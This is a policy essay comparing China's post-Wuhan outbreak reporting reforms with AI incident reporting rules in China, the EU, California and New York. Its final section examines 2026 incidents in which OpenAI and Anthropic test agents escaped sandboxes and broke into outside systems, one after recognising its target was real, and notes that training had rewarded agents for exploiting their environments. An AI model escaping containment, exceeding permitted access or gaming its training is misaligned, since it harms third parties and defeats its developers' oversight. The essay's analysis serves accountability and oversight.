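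The immunity would have given little protection to the two best-known doctors in Wuhan. Li Wenliang warned his classmates in a chat group, which is not a report to the authorities. He believed the patients had SARS, so he did not knowingly spread a falsehood, but local officials would again have been the first to judge that. Ai Fen did report internally, but her hospital reprimanded her for sharing the photograph, and the article covers legal liability and doesn't mention discipline at work.

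The surveillance measures of December 2025 may even make such warnings riskier. An article that deals mainly with data security and patients' privacy forbids any organisation or individual to "leak" information about outbreaks. Read literally, the ban would cover the two Wuhan notices that appeared on WeChat on 30 December 2019, from which the head of China CDC learned of the outbreak. Officials may, however, apply it only to stolen records.

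### Rewards and tips from the public

On 9 February 2026 the administration and other departments introduced rewards for the first people and institutions to report a major outbreak. The National Medical Center for Infectious Diseases summarises the scheme in its monthly bulletin (国家传染病医学中心, 2026). An individual can receive up to 10,000 yuan per outbreak and gets priority for professional honours. The province checks who reported first, and the local authorities publish the names and pay the rewards. The national authorities publicly commend areas that detect a major outbreak in time.

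The money is a negligible incentive for everyday reporting. If hospitals reported the 300,000 patients a year who might meet the criteria for pneumonia of unknown cause, and ten of those reports each earned the maximum, the reward would average 0.33 yuan per report. Few doctors would fill in a form and collect specimens for that. The reward could matter more to a doctor who has already noticed several strange cases and is deciding whether to report them.

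The commendation for whole areas may prove more useful than the cash, because it gives local leaders something to gain from reporting an outbreak. They would have to weigh it against the damage an outbreak does to their reputation and the local economy. The scheme also lets the province where the outbreak happened decide who deserves a reward. Provincial officials who had suppressed the first report would have little wish to honour the person who made it.

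Under the November 2025 notice, provinces are to accept tips from the public through health hotlines, government service lines, websites and WeChat, check the tips and protect the data. A stallholder or a patient's relative could thus report a concern without going through a hospital. China CDC coordinates the work nationally.

Public reporting was weak at the start of 2025. *2025年我国传染病疫情公众线索感知工作情况调查分析*, a survey of 3,259 CDCs in the first quarter of that year, found that more than 81% had advice or duty telephone lines that could take outbreak tips from the public, but only about an eighth had a website for reporting them. Most of the telephone lines had typically received no outbreak tips in 2024. Nearly 93% of the centers' advice lines recorded calls on paper, and only about a tenth of the centers planned to connect their lines to the provincial warning platform. The November notice may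 have improved this, but people still need to know that the lines exist before they can use them.

### Who may announce an outbreak

Wuhan's mayor said in 2020 that he could not release information without authorisation. A mayor could not give that reason under the new law. During an outbreak, the disease control bureau of the affected county, city or province must publish the name of the disease, where it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths. The national administration publishes this information once the disease crosses provincial borders. The law would have required Wuhan to publish its suspected cases on 11 January 2020 along with the 41 confirmed ones.

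Public warnings follow a different procedure. The administration's trial measures on early warning, issued in July 2025, let CDCs give the public "health risk tips" on their own authority. This is a modest gain, since CDCs previously couldn't tell the public about a danger they had detected. But the local government must decide whether to issue a formal warning, which can trigger an emergency plan and the closure of public places. The CDC proposes the warning to the bureau, which consults experts and then takes the proposal to the government with the health commission.

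A local government can therefore still delay a warning by finding the evidence insufficient. Its disease control bureau is legally required to publish case numbers in the meantime, but the bureau is part of the same government. The law allows higher authorities to correct false or incomplete figures, but they need to know the true figures to do so.

### Early evidence and Yang's verdict

An official of the national legislature, which wrote the revised infectious disease law, expects it to improve China's capacity to deal with diseases of unknown origin (Cao, 2025, *Revised infectious disease law strengthens public health system*, China Daily).

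The network still handles familiar diseases on a large scale. Hospitals reported 1.9 million cases of notifiable disease in January 2026, mostly influenza. Officials have also added diseases to the list quickly. Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne infection, was not on the list when the legislature passed the law in April 2025, but China CDC's rules of April 2026 include it.

Outbreaks of known diseases do not test the part of the reporting system that failed in Wuhan. *2025年11月中国需关注的突发公共卫生事件风险评估*, an expert assessment of the risks for November 2025, discusses influenza, chikungunya, dengue, norovirus, mpox and several others, all of which have a name and a laboratory test.

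Emergency exercises are more relevant to what went wrong in Wuhan, but they train people to respond to an outbreak they have been told about, and in December 2019 the difficulty was getting anyone to tell Beijing that there was one. In 2024 the administration asked local health authorities to prioritize rehearsing their response to clusters of pneumonia of unknown cause, and Yang describes drills all over the country. China had already held similar exercises before the outbreak. The national exercise of July 2019 used a novel coronavirus as its scenario, and Hubei rehearsed for an imported case of MERS before Wuhan hosted the military games that autumn.

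Chinese researchers have also found gaps outside the hospitals. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated health surveillance and early warning systems in China*, reviewed 30 papers and judged current systems inadequate for detecting diseases early as they pass from animals to people. Separate departments monitor wildlife, livestock and human patients. The 742 national stations that monitor disease in wild animals send their findings up through city and provincial authorities, much as reports of human disease were sent before 2004.

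Yang gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether China will handle the next new disease better. The reforms make it harder for a single hospital or city to hold back a warning, and they let officials act before they know the cause. Yang expects the greatest improvement in the middle and later stages of an outbreak, once the leadership has decided that the threat is serious. The first days, when the threat is uncertain, remain the hardest because officials may still suffer for reporting bad news.

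The text of the laws supports this caution. Under the Infectious Diseases Law, reporting follows the principle of "territorial management", and the emergency law puts Party committees in charge and makes the county government responsible for the first response. These arrangements are practical because someone local must trace contacts and find hospital beds. But they also mean that the officials with the most to lose from an outbreak still supervise most of the people who might report it.

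The laws do even less to prevent delay by national leaders. They require the national administration to publish accurate information when an outbreak crosses provincial borders, as COVID-19 had by mid-January 2020. But only a higher administrative body can punish a department for staying silent, and the only one above the national departments is the State Council, which answers to the Party leadership. If the leaders again chose to prepare in private for six days, no one in the reporting chain could overrule them.

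## Where AI incident reports go in China, the European Union and the United States

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. China, the European Union and California already require companies to report some of these events, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Companies report directly to a central authority only under the EU's rules for the largest AI models. In China an ordinary firm reports to its province, and in the United States a developer reports to a state government. The laws also define incidents so differently that few events would be reportable under all of them.

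### China's cybersecurity rules

China's most detailed reporting duty for AI companies comes from its cybersecurity rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. The measures apply to every network operator in the country, including foreign firms, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes a company that offers a chatbot online.

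| Who has the incident | First report goes to | Deadline | Time the recipient then has to tell Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The authority in charge of its sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central government body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Any other firm | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour |

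The measures sort incidents into four grades: ordinary, relatively major, major and particularly major. Firms must report incidents of the second grade or higher, according to *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. A leak of the personal data of more than one million people is enough to require a report. In a December 2023 draft of the grading guide, the top grade started at a leak affecting 100 million people, a direct loss of 100 million yuan, or an incident that disrupted water, power or transport for ten million people. The final figures may differ.

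An incident's grade determines whether officials in Beijing learn of it. Mayer Brown (2025) writes that a provincial office only has to pass on major and particularly major incidents. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English version of the measures, has no such limit for ordinary firms. Mayer Brown is probably right, since the same translation includes the limit for infrastructure operators and central government bodies.

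An ordinary AI firm therefore reports to an office within the provincial Party and government apparatus, and the law allows a report of a relatively major incident to go no further. This is closer to the way Chinese hospitals reported outbreaks after 2004 than to the direct route for single cases.

The measures give both companies and government offices reasons to report. A company and its responsible staff face heavier penalties if a late, incomplete or false report leads to significant harm. The Cybersecurity Law sets the fines, and since a revision took effect in January 2026 the maximum has been 10 million yuan, for breaches with especially serious consequences. A company that took proper precautions and reported on time may get a lower penalty or none. Government offices are also held accountable if they fail to follow the procedure.

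Anyone can also report an incident by hotline (12387), website, email or fax. If national staff handle these reports, the central government can learn of an incident that provincial officials have withheld.

### Which AI failures count in China

The definition of a cybersecurity incident, as translated by CBL Translations, covers events that harm networks, information systems or data and adversely affect the country, society or economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, a technical flaw or a natural disaster. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) would therefore cause a cybersecurity incident if it deleted a hospital's records or broke into another company's servers. DLA Piper (2025) notes that illegal content posted by attackers on a company's website can also count once enough people have seen it. The same reasoning might apply to illegal content from a hijacked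 chatbot.

Many of the failures that worry AI researchers fall outside the definition. A chatbot that persuades someone to take a fatal dose of medicine harms no network or data, and neither does a model that deceives its developers during a test or gives a user instructions for making a pathogen.

China's AI rules fill only part of this gap. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The measures set no deadline in hours. In February 2025 the government added AI risks to its national emergency plan, and later that year the national cybersecurity standards committee published a voluntary guide to handling emergencies in generative AI services.

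### One leak, hour by hour

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province, runs an AI assistant that can read and edit its customer database. While doing a routine task, the assistant copies the records of three million people to a public web page. The company doesn't operate critical infrastructure.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | An engineer finds the page, and the four hours begin |
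| 09:30 | The company takes the page down, counts the records and grades the leak as relatively major |
| By 13:00 | The company tells the Zhejiang cyberspace office which systems are affected, when it found the leak, how large the leak is and what it has done |
| By 14:00 | Zhejiang would have to tell Beijing if the leak were major, but for three million people it has no such duty |
| Within 24 hours | The company sends anything it could not work out in time, such as the cause and the likely further harm |
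| Within 30 days of resolving the incident | The company submits a full analysis of causes, damage and responsibility |

If the assistant had published the records of 150 million people, a report would have had to reach Beijing by 14:00 on Monday, five hours after the engineer found the page. For an infrastructure operator, the deadline would have been 90 minutes. These deadlines are very short by international standards, and a company that meets them will often not yet know why its system went wrong.

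If the engineer had caught the assistant just before it published anything, the company would have had nothing to report, because the event would have harmed no data. But the assistant would have had the same fault, and other companies using it might have been in equal danger.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates two reporting routes. The first is for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or serves as a safety component of a medical device. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Article 73 requires the provider of such a system to notify the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. This authority checks whether products obey EU law.

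A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" considerably widens the duty to report. *Serious incident reporting*, Standard Intelligence's guide to the article, gives the example of a system that misreads a patient's medical data and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. The incident counts even though the doctor made the decision.

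The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than two days after learning of a widespread breach or an infrastructure failure, ten days after learning of a death, and 15 days in other cases. It can send an incomplete report first. The national authority must then immediately notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of every serious incident, whether or not the authority has acted. Unlike a Chinese provincial office, it may not lawfully withhold the less serious reports.

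As of December 2026, this route is mostly not yet in operation, because a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

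Article 73 was apparently not postponed and began to apply on 2 August 2026 with the rest of the act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the article that defines a high-risk system is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A company can hardly have a duty to report on its high-risk systems before that definition applies, so the first enforceable reports will probably come in December 2027. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

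The act leaves the penalty largely to national law. Article 73 is not in the act's list of breaches for which providers can be fined 3% of turnover.

### The largest models in the European Union

The second EU route is already in operation and covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

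This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The act does not specify what counts as undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in July 2025, does:

| What the model helped to cause | First report to the AI Office |
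|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. While the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed still has the legal duty, but must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. The Commission has issued a reporting template for these models.

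This rule is the closest of any in the three jurisdictions to how a Chinese hospital reports a measles case. No national authority has to approve the report before it reaches Brussels. The company still decides whether its model was involved and whether the harm was serious, as a hospital decides whether a patient has measles.

The Digital Omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new powers chiefly concern systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office, rather than a national regulator, will often supervise these systems.

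The AI Act has a potentially important exemption for AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this clause in the amended text. It is debatable how far the exemption covers accidents during a company's internal tests of a model it intends to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed an accident in which a model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.

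### California

California's law on the largest models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
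2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition covers only harm that happens in certain ways, including through expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

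Only the fourth kind of incident resembles an early warning, because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. The first is narrow, since the theft of even the most powerful model would not trigger a report until someone was injured.

Under the statutory text that CounselStack reproduces, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

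Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of how dangerous their models might be when used inside the company. These summaries may be as useful as the incident reports, because developers have to send them even when nothing has gone wrong.

All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation only from those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

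The public will see little of these incident reports because California's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor will receive them, possibly without the passages that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The office may, but need not, pass reports to the federal government. Its first annual summary for the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

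### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the original would impose broad duties relating to large models "without adequate specificity".

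From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of the time that California allows. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats this as one of the main differences between the two states' laws. Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the public will also be able to report incidents, and that each report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. According to AlgeriaTech, the penalties are one million dollars for a first violation and up to three million for later ones.

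The choice of office may matter more than the deadline. The original plan would have put the state's homeland security and emergency division in charge. The financial regulator has more experience inspecting and punishing companies, but less experience responding to physical emergencies.

Congress has created no general duty to report AI incidents. Some older rules cover AI in particular products. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and the federal road safety agency collects reports of crashes involving automated driving systems. A fatal error by an AI system in a pacemaker would therefore be reported directly to the federal government. But a report that a frontier model had deceived its developer would go to California's state government, and the federal government would see it only if California or the company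 chose to share it.

Both states have prepared for a federal system. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, and California's can do something similar. If Congress or a federal agency created an equivalent channel, developers might then file a single report with the federal government.

### Four incidents under three sets of rules

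The incidents in this table are invented. In each, the company and its model are large enough for the rules to apply. The EU column refers to the rules for the largest models.

| Incident | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent publishes three million people's data | Report within 4 hours | Probably report within 5 days | No report |
| A chatbot's medical advice leads to one death | Not a cybersecurity incident | Report within 10 days | No report |
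| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report only if the loss passes a threshold | Report within 5 days | No report |
| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, with no harm yet | Not a cybersecurity incident | Probably no report | Report within 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Other laws would require some of these events to be reported. EU privacy law, for example, gives a company 72 hours to report a data leak to a data protection authority. But officials there would treat the leak as a privacy problem and might never learn much about the agent that caused it.

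The table also shows that the three systems have little in common. China's rules cover damage to computer systems, the EU's cover harm to people and society, and California's cover catastrophes and signs that one may be coming. A company could comply with all three and report different failures to each government.

### Employees who report

When a company keeps an incident to itself, its employees may be the only people who can tell the authorities. California's SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting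 channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that outside firms that test models for the developer get no protection from retaliation, though they may be the first to see a danger. It also says that the harm must meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophe, and that it is unclear what the state will do with the reports it gets.

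New York labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to National Law Review, the RAISE Act also bans retaliation against employees who inform the developer or the attorney general, though this apparently describes the version Hochul first signed.

EU protection covers more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report, and they may go to an authority without telling their employer first. The AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for such reports in November 2025. Because the directive protects reports of breaches of law, an employee who reports a frightening but lawful near miss has a weaker claim to protection.

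China's measures encourage individuals to report cybersecurity incidents, and its Cybersecurity Law requires the authorities to keep informants' identities confidential and protect their lawful rights. Neither is specific to AI companies. An employee who reports through the provincial route relies on officials to keep their identity confidential, and those officials may know the company well and have an interest in its success.

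### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the US had proposed a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security. On 25 September the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed the agreement the next day, but wrote "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements and compares the channel to the Cold War nuclear hotline.

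In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). For instance, if an American model escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, a quick message could help persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident and not an act of war.

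The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work. Bessent gave no start date or procedure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). As of 17 November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without shared criteria each side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

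Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That is a separate subject from incident alerts.

Even a well-staffed channel between the two governments could carry only what they already knew. The US federal government may not see reports that go to California, and China's central government may not see the less serious ones that go to the provinces. Each government would then have to decide whether to tell its main rival about a failure that might be embarrassing or reveal what its companies' models can do.

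### The routes compared

This table gives the position in early December 2026. "Central" means Beijing, the European Commission or the US federal government.

| Route | First recipient | Longest time allowed | Maximum penalty | Does the first report reach a central authority? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, critical infrastructure | Sector authority and police | 1 hour | 10 million yuan | No, but major incidents follow within 30 minutes | In force |
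| China, ordinary firm | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 10 million yuan | No, but major incidents follow within 1 hour | In force |
| EU, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | Set largely by national law | No, but the authority must pass on every serious incident immediately | Probably no effect until December 2027 |
| EU, largest models | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | In force |
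| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | No, and the state need not pass it on | In force |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| US–China channel | The other government | Not published | None announced | It runs between the two central governments | Agreed; no start date published by mid-November |

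## What the Wuhan failure implies for AI incident channels

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had reached the open internet and broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are the best available test of the new reporting rules. They can also be compared with each weakness that Wuhan exposed: the missing disease category, the approvals, the case definition, the lack of incentives, the risk of overload and China CDC's lack of authority.

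Lawyers, politicians and executives have argued about the 2026 AI incidents in terms of EU law, published logs and outside evaluators. They were not writing about epidemics, so the parallels with Wuhan are inferences from the records of the outbreak and of the AI incidents.

### How the incidents came to light

The public first learned of the incident from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible. The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

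On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source of the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without the victim's own investigation. It probably would have, because its internal inquiry led it to ask Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives this account, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

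OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet from a test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

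Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The company searched its records only after reading OpenAI's disclosure, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that helped run the tests had left the test machines connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Meta later disclosed similar events.

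| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| April | First of Anthropic's incidents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | Monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI's staff on call |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public, but not who was responsible |
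| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | The public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies those affected | Two of the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings | The public |

On 31 July a European Commission official told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official gave no dates, but the Commission still got more direct notice than the head of China CDC, who read about the Wuhan outbreak in chat groups.

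Most of the delay came before the companies understood what had happened. At least twelve weeks passed between Anthropic's first incident and its discovery, and about six between the sighting in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face. Once the companies knew, they seem to have told the Commission within days, so a shorter legal deadline would have changed little. The 2016 Anhui study found much the same problem in hospitals, where doctors did not recognise which patients they had to report.

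The delay did some damage. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved the same testing partner and the same kind of error, so noticing the first would probably have prevented the later ones. At OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, so the longer nobody intervened, the more chances it had to reinforce the behaviour.

### No category for a new kind of event

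In 2019, a hospital could enter an unnamed disease only as pneumonia of unknown cause. The EU's voluntary code for the largest AI models is better in this respect because it lists a model's escape among the events to report. But lawyers dispute whether the law behind the code applies where these escapes happened.

The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and The Next Web concludes that the duty to report serious incidents may not have covered it. The exemption would give OpenAI less protection for the other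 model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not internal-only.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty and that legislators would have to update the law if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, argued that the act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

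Uuk's argument fits the act's purpose better than it fits the act's wording. Legislators presumably had planned trials in mind when they excluded real-world testing from the exemption, and neither company planned to attack anyone. The Commission's argument may be stronger because it does not depend on whether the escape was deliberate. But it would also bring much ordinary laboratory work under the act, which the exemption was meant to prevent.

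A broad exemption for pre-release tests would leave a serious gap in reporting. Companies test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do, so dangerous new behaviour will often appear first in a test. China's reporting rules had a similar gap before 2020, because they left out the commercial laboratories that first identified the coronavirus.

Both companies briefed the Commission anyway, but a less cooperative company could have stayed silent with a credible legal argument. California's law would probably not have required a report either, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed.

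China's experience is another reason to be cautious about categories. China had one for unexplained pneumonia, but the two hospitals in the Anhui study entered no patients in it. For an "unexplained behaviour" box on an AI incident form to work, engineers would need to know it exists and have a reason to tick it.

### The company as its own gatekeeper

AI developers can report directly to the EU's AI Office, but someone still has to decide to send a report. In a hospital, the treating doctor needed the agreement of senior colleagues to report a case. At OpenAI, the staff on call judged the alert of 27 June by themselves. They were deciding whether to stop a test and may never have considered reporting the alert outside the company. Hospital staff in Anhui made a similar mistake when they entered nothing because an influenza test was negative. Both groups handled an unfamiliar event as part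 of a routine they knew.

The published accounts suggest that both companies missed signals, not that managers suppressed a report as Wuhan's officials did. However, the companies wrote most of these accounts. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating its agents. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces part of their findings, reports that they focused on 7 to 13 July, so their investigation largely did not cover the warnings of May and June.

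The EU's whistleblower rules let an engineer bypass an internal gatekeeper by reporting breaches of the AI Act to the authorities without permission. This would help an engineer who thinks managers are hiding something, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the people who saw the alert thought it was harmless.

### Who decides what counts

Wuhan's requirement that cases have a link to the market excluded most of the patients who could have shown that the virus spread between people. Public bodies write the definitions in AI law, so companies cannot narrow them as openly. But companies still judge first whether an event meets the definition.

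A company also decides where to look. Anthropic searched only cybersecurity tests in which its models could have reached the internet. This was a sensible place to start and produced a clear result, but it would have missed an escape during another kind of test. Similarly, a search for pneumonia patients only among market workers would miss patients elsewhere.

OpenAI's account grew as its review went on. On 21 July it described the break-in at Hugging Face. A week later it added that its models had used four accounts on other services in the same incident, and a few more in other tests. The August report described how the agents had also got deep into OpenAI's own systems. At the start of September, MLex reported a further incident involving a German website. Wuhan's published total fell while its hospitals filled. A growing count, by contrast, can be a sign of honest investigation, and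 OpenAI published much of this itself.

How developers describe incidents matters as well as how many they count. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It points out that its instructions had told the models they had no internet access, and that its newest model stopped once it recognised a target as real. Both points are fair, but an older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic accepts that another model's conduct fell short. A developer will usually be able to describe an accident as a problem with the test. Under a rule like California's, where reporting depends on deception and loss of control, that description could determine whether anyone reports the accident.

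An outside body could reduce this problem by writing the search criteria itself. After a first report, a regulator could order every large developer to search its records for the same pattern and report how many cases it found, even if it found none. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to do such a review voluntarily.

### What a report costs

An AI developer that reports an escape takes on legal risk, whereas a Chinese doctor who reported an unexplained pneumonia took on extra work and learned little in return. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. By December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

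Reporting an incident should not exempt a company from penalties, even if it deserves credit for the report. In this case, other organisations' systems had been harmed, and people close to the Commission's inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents might amount to a failure to assess risks.

Penalties do create a problem, though, because a company that never searches its records may never learn that it has anything to report. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to look. If it hadn't, the three organisations might never have known, and no deadline would have started. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers. But a company that stays silent risks those fines only once the regulator knows what to ask.

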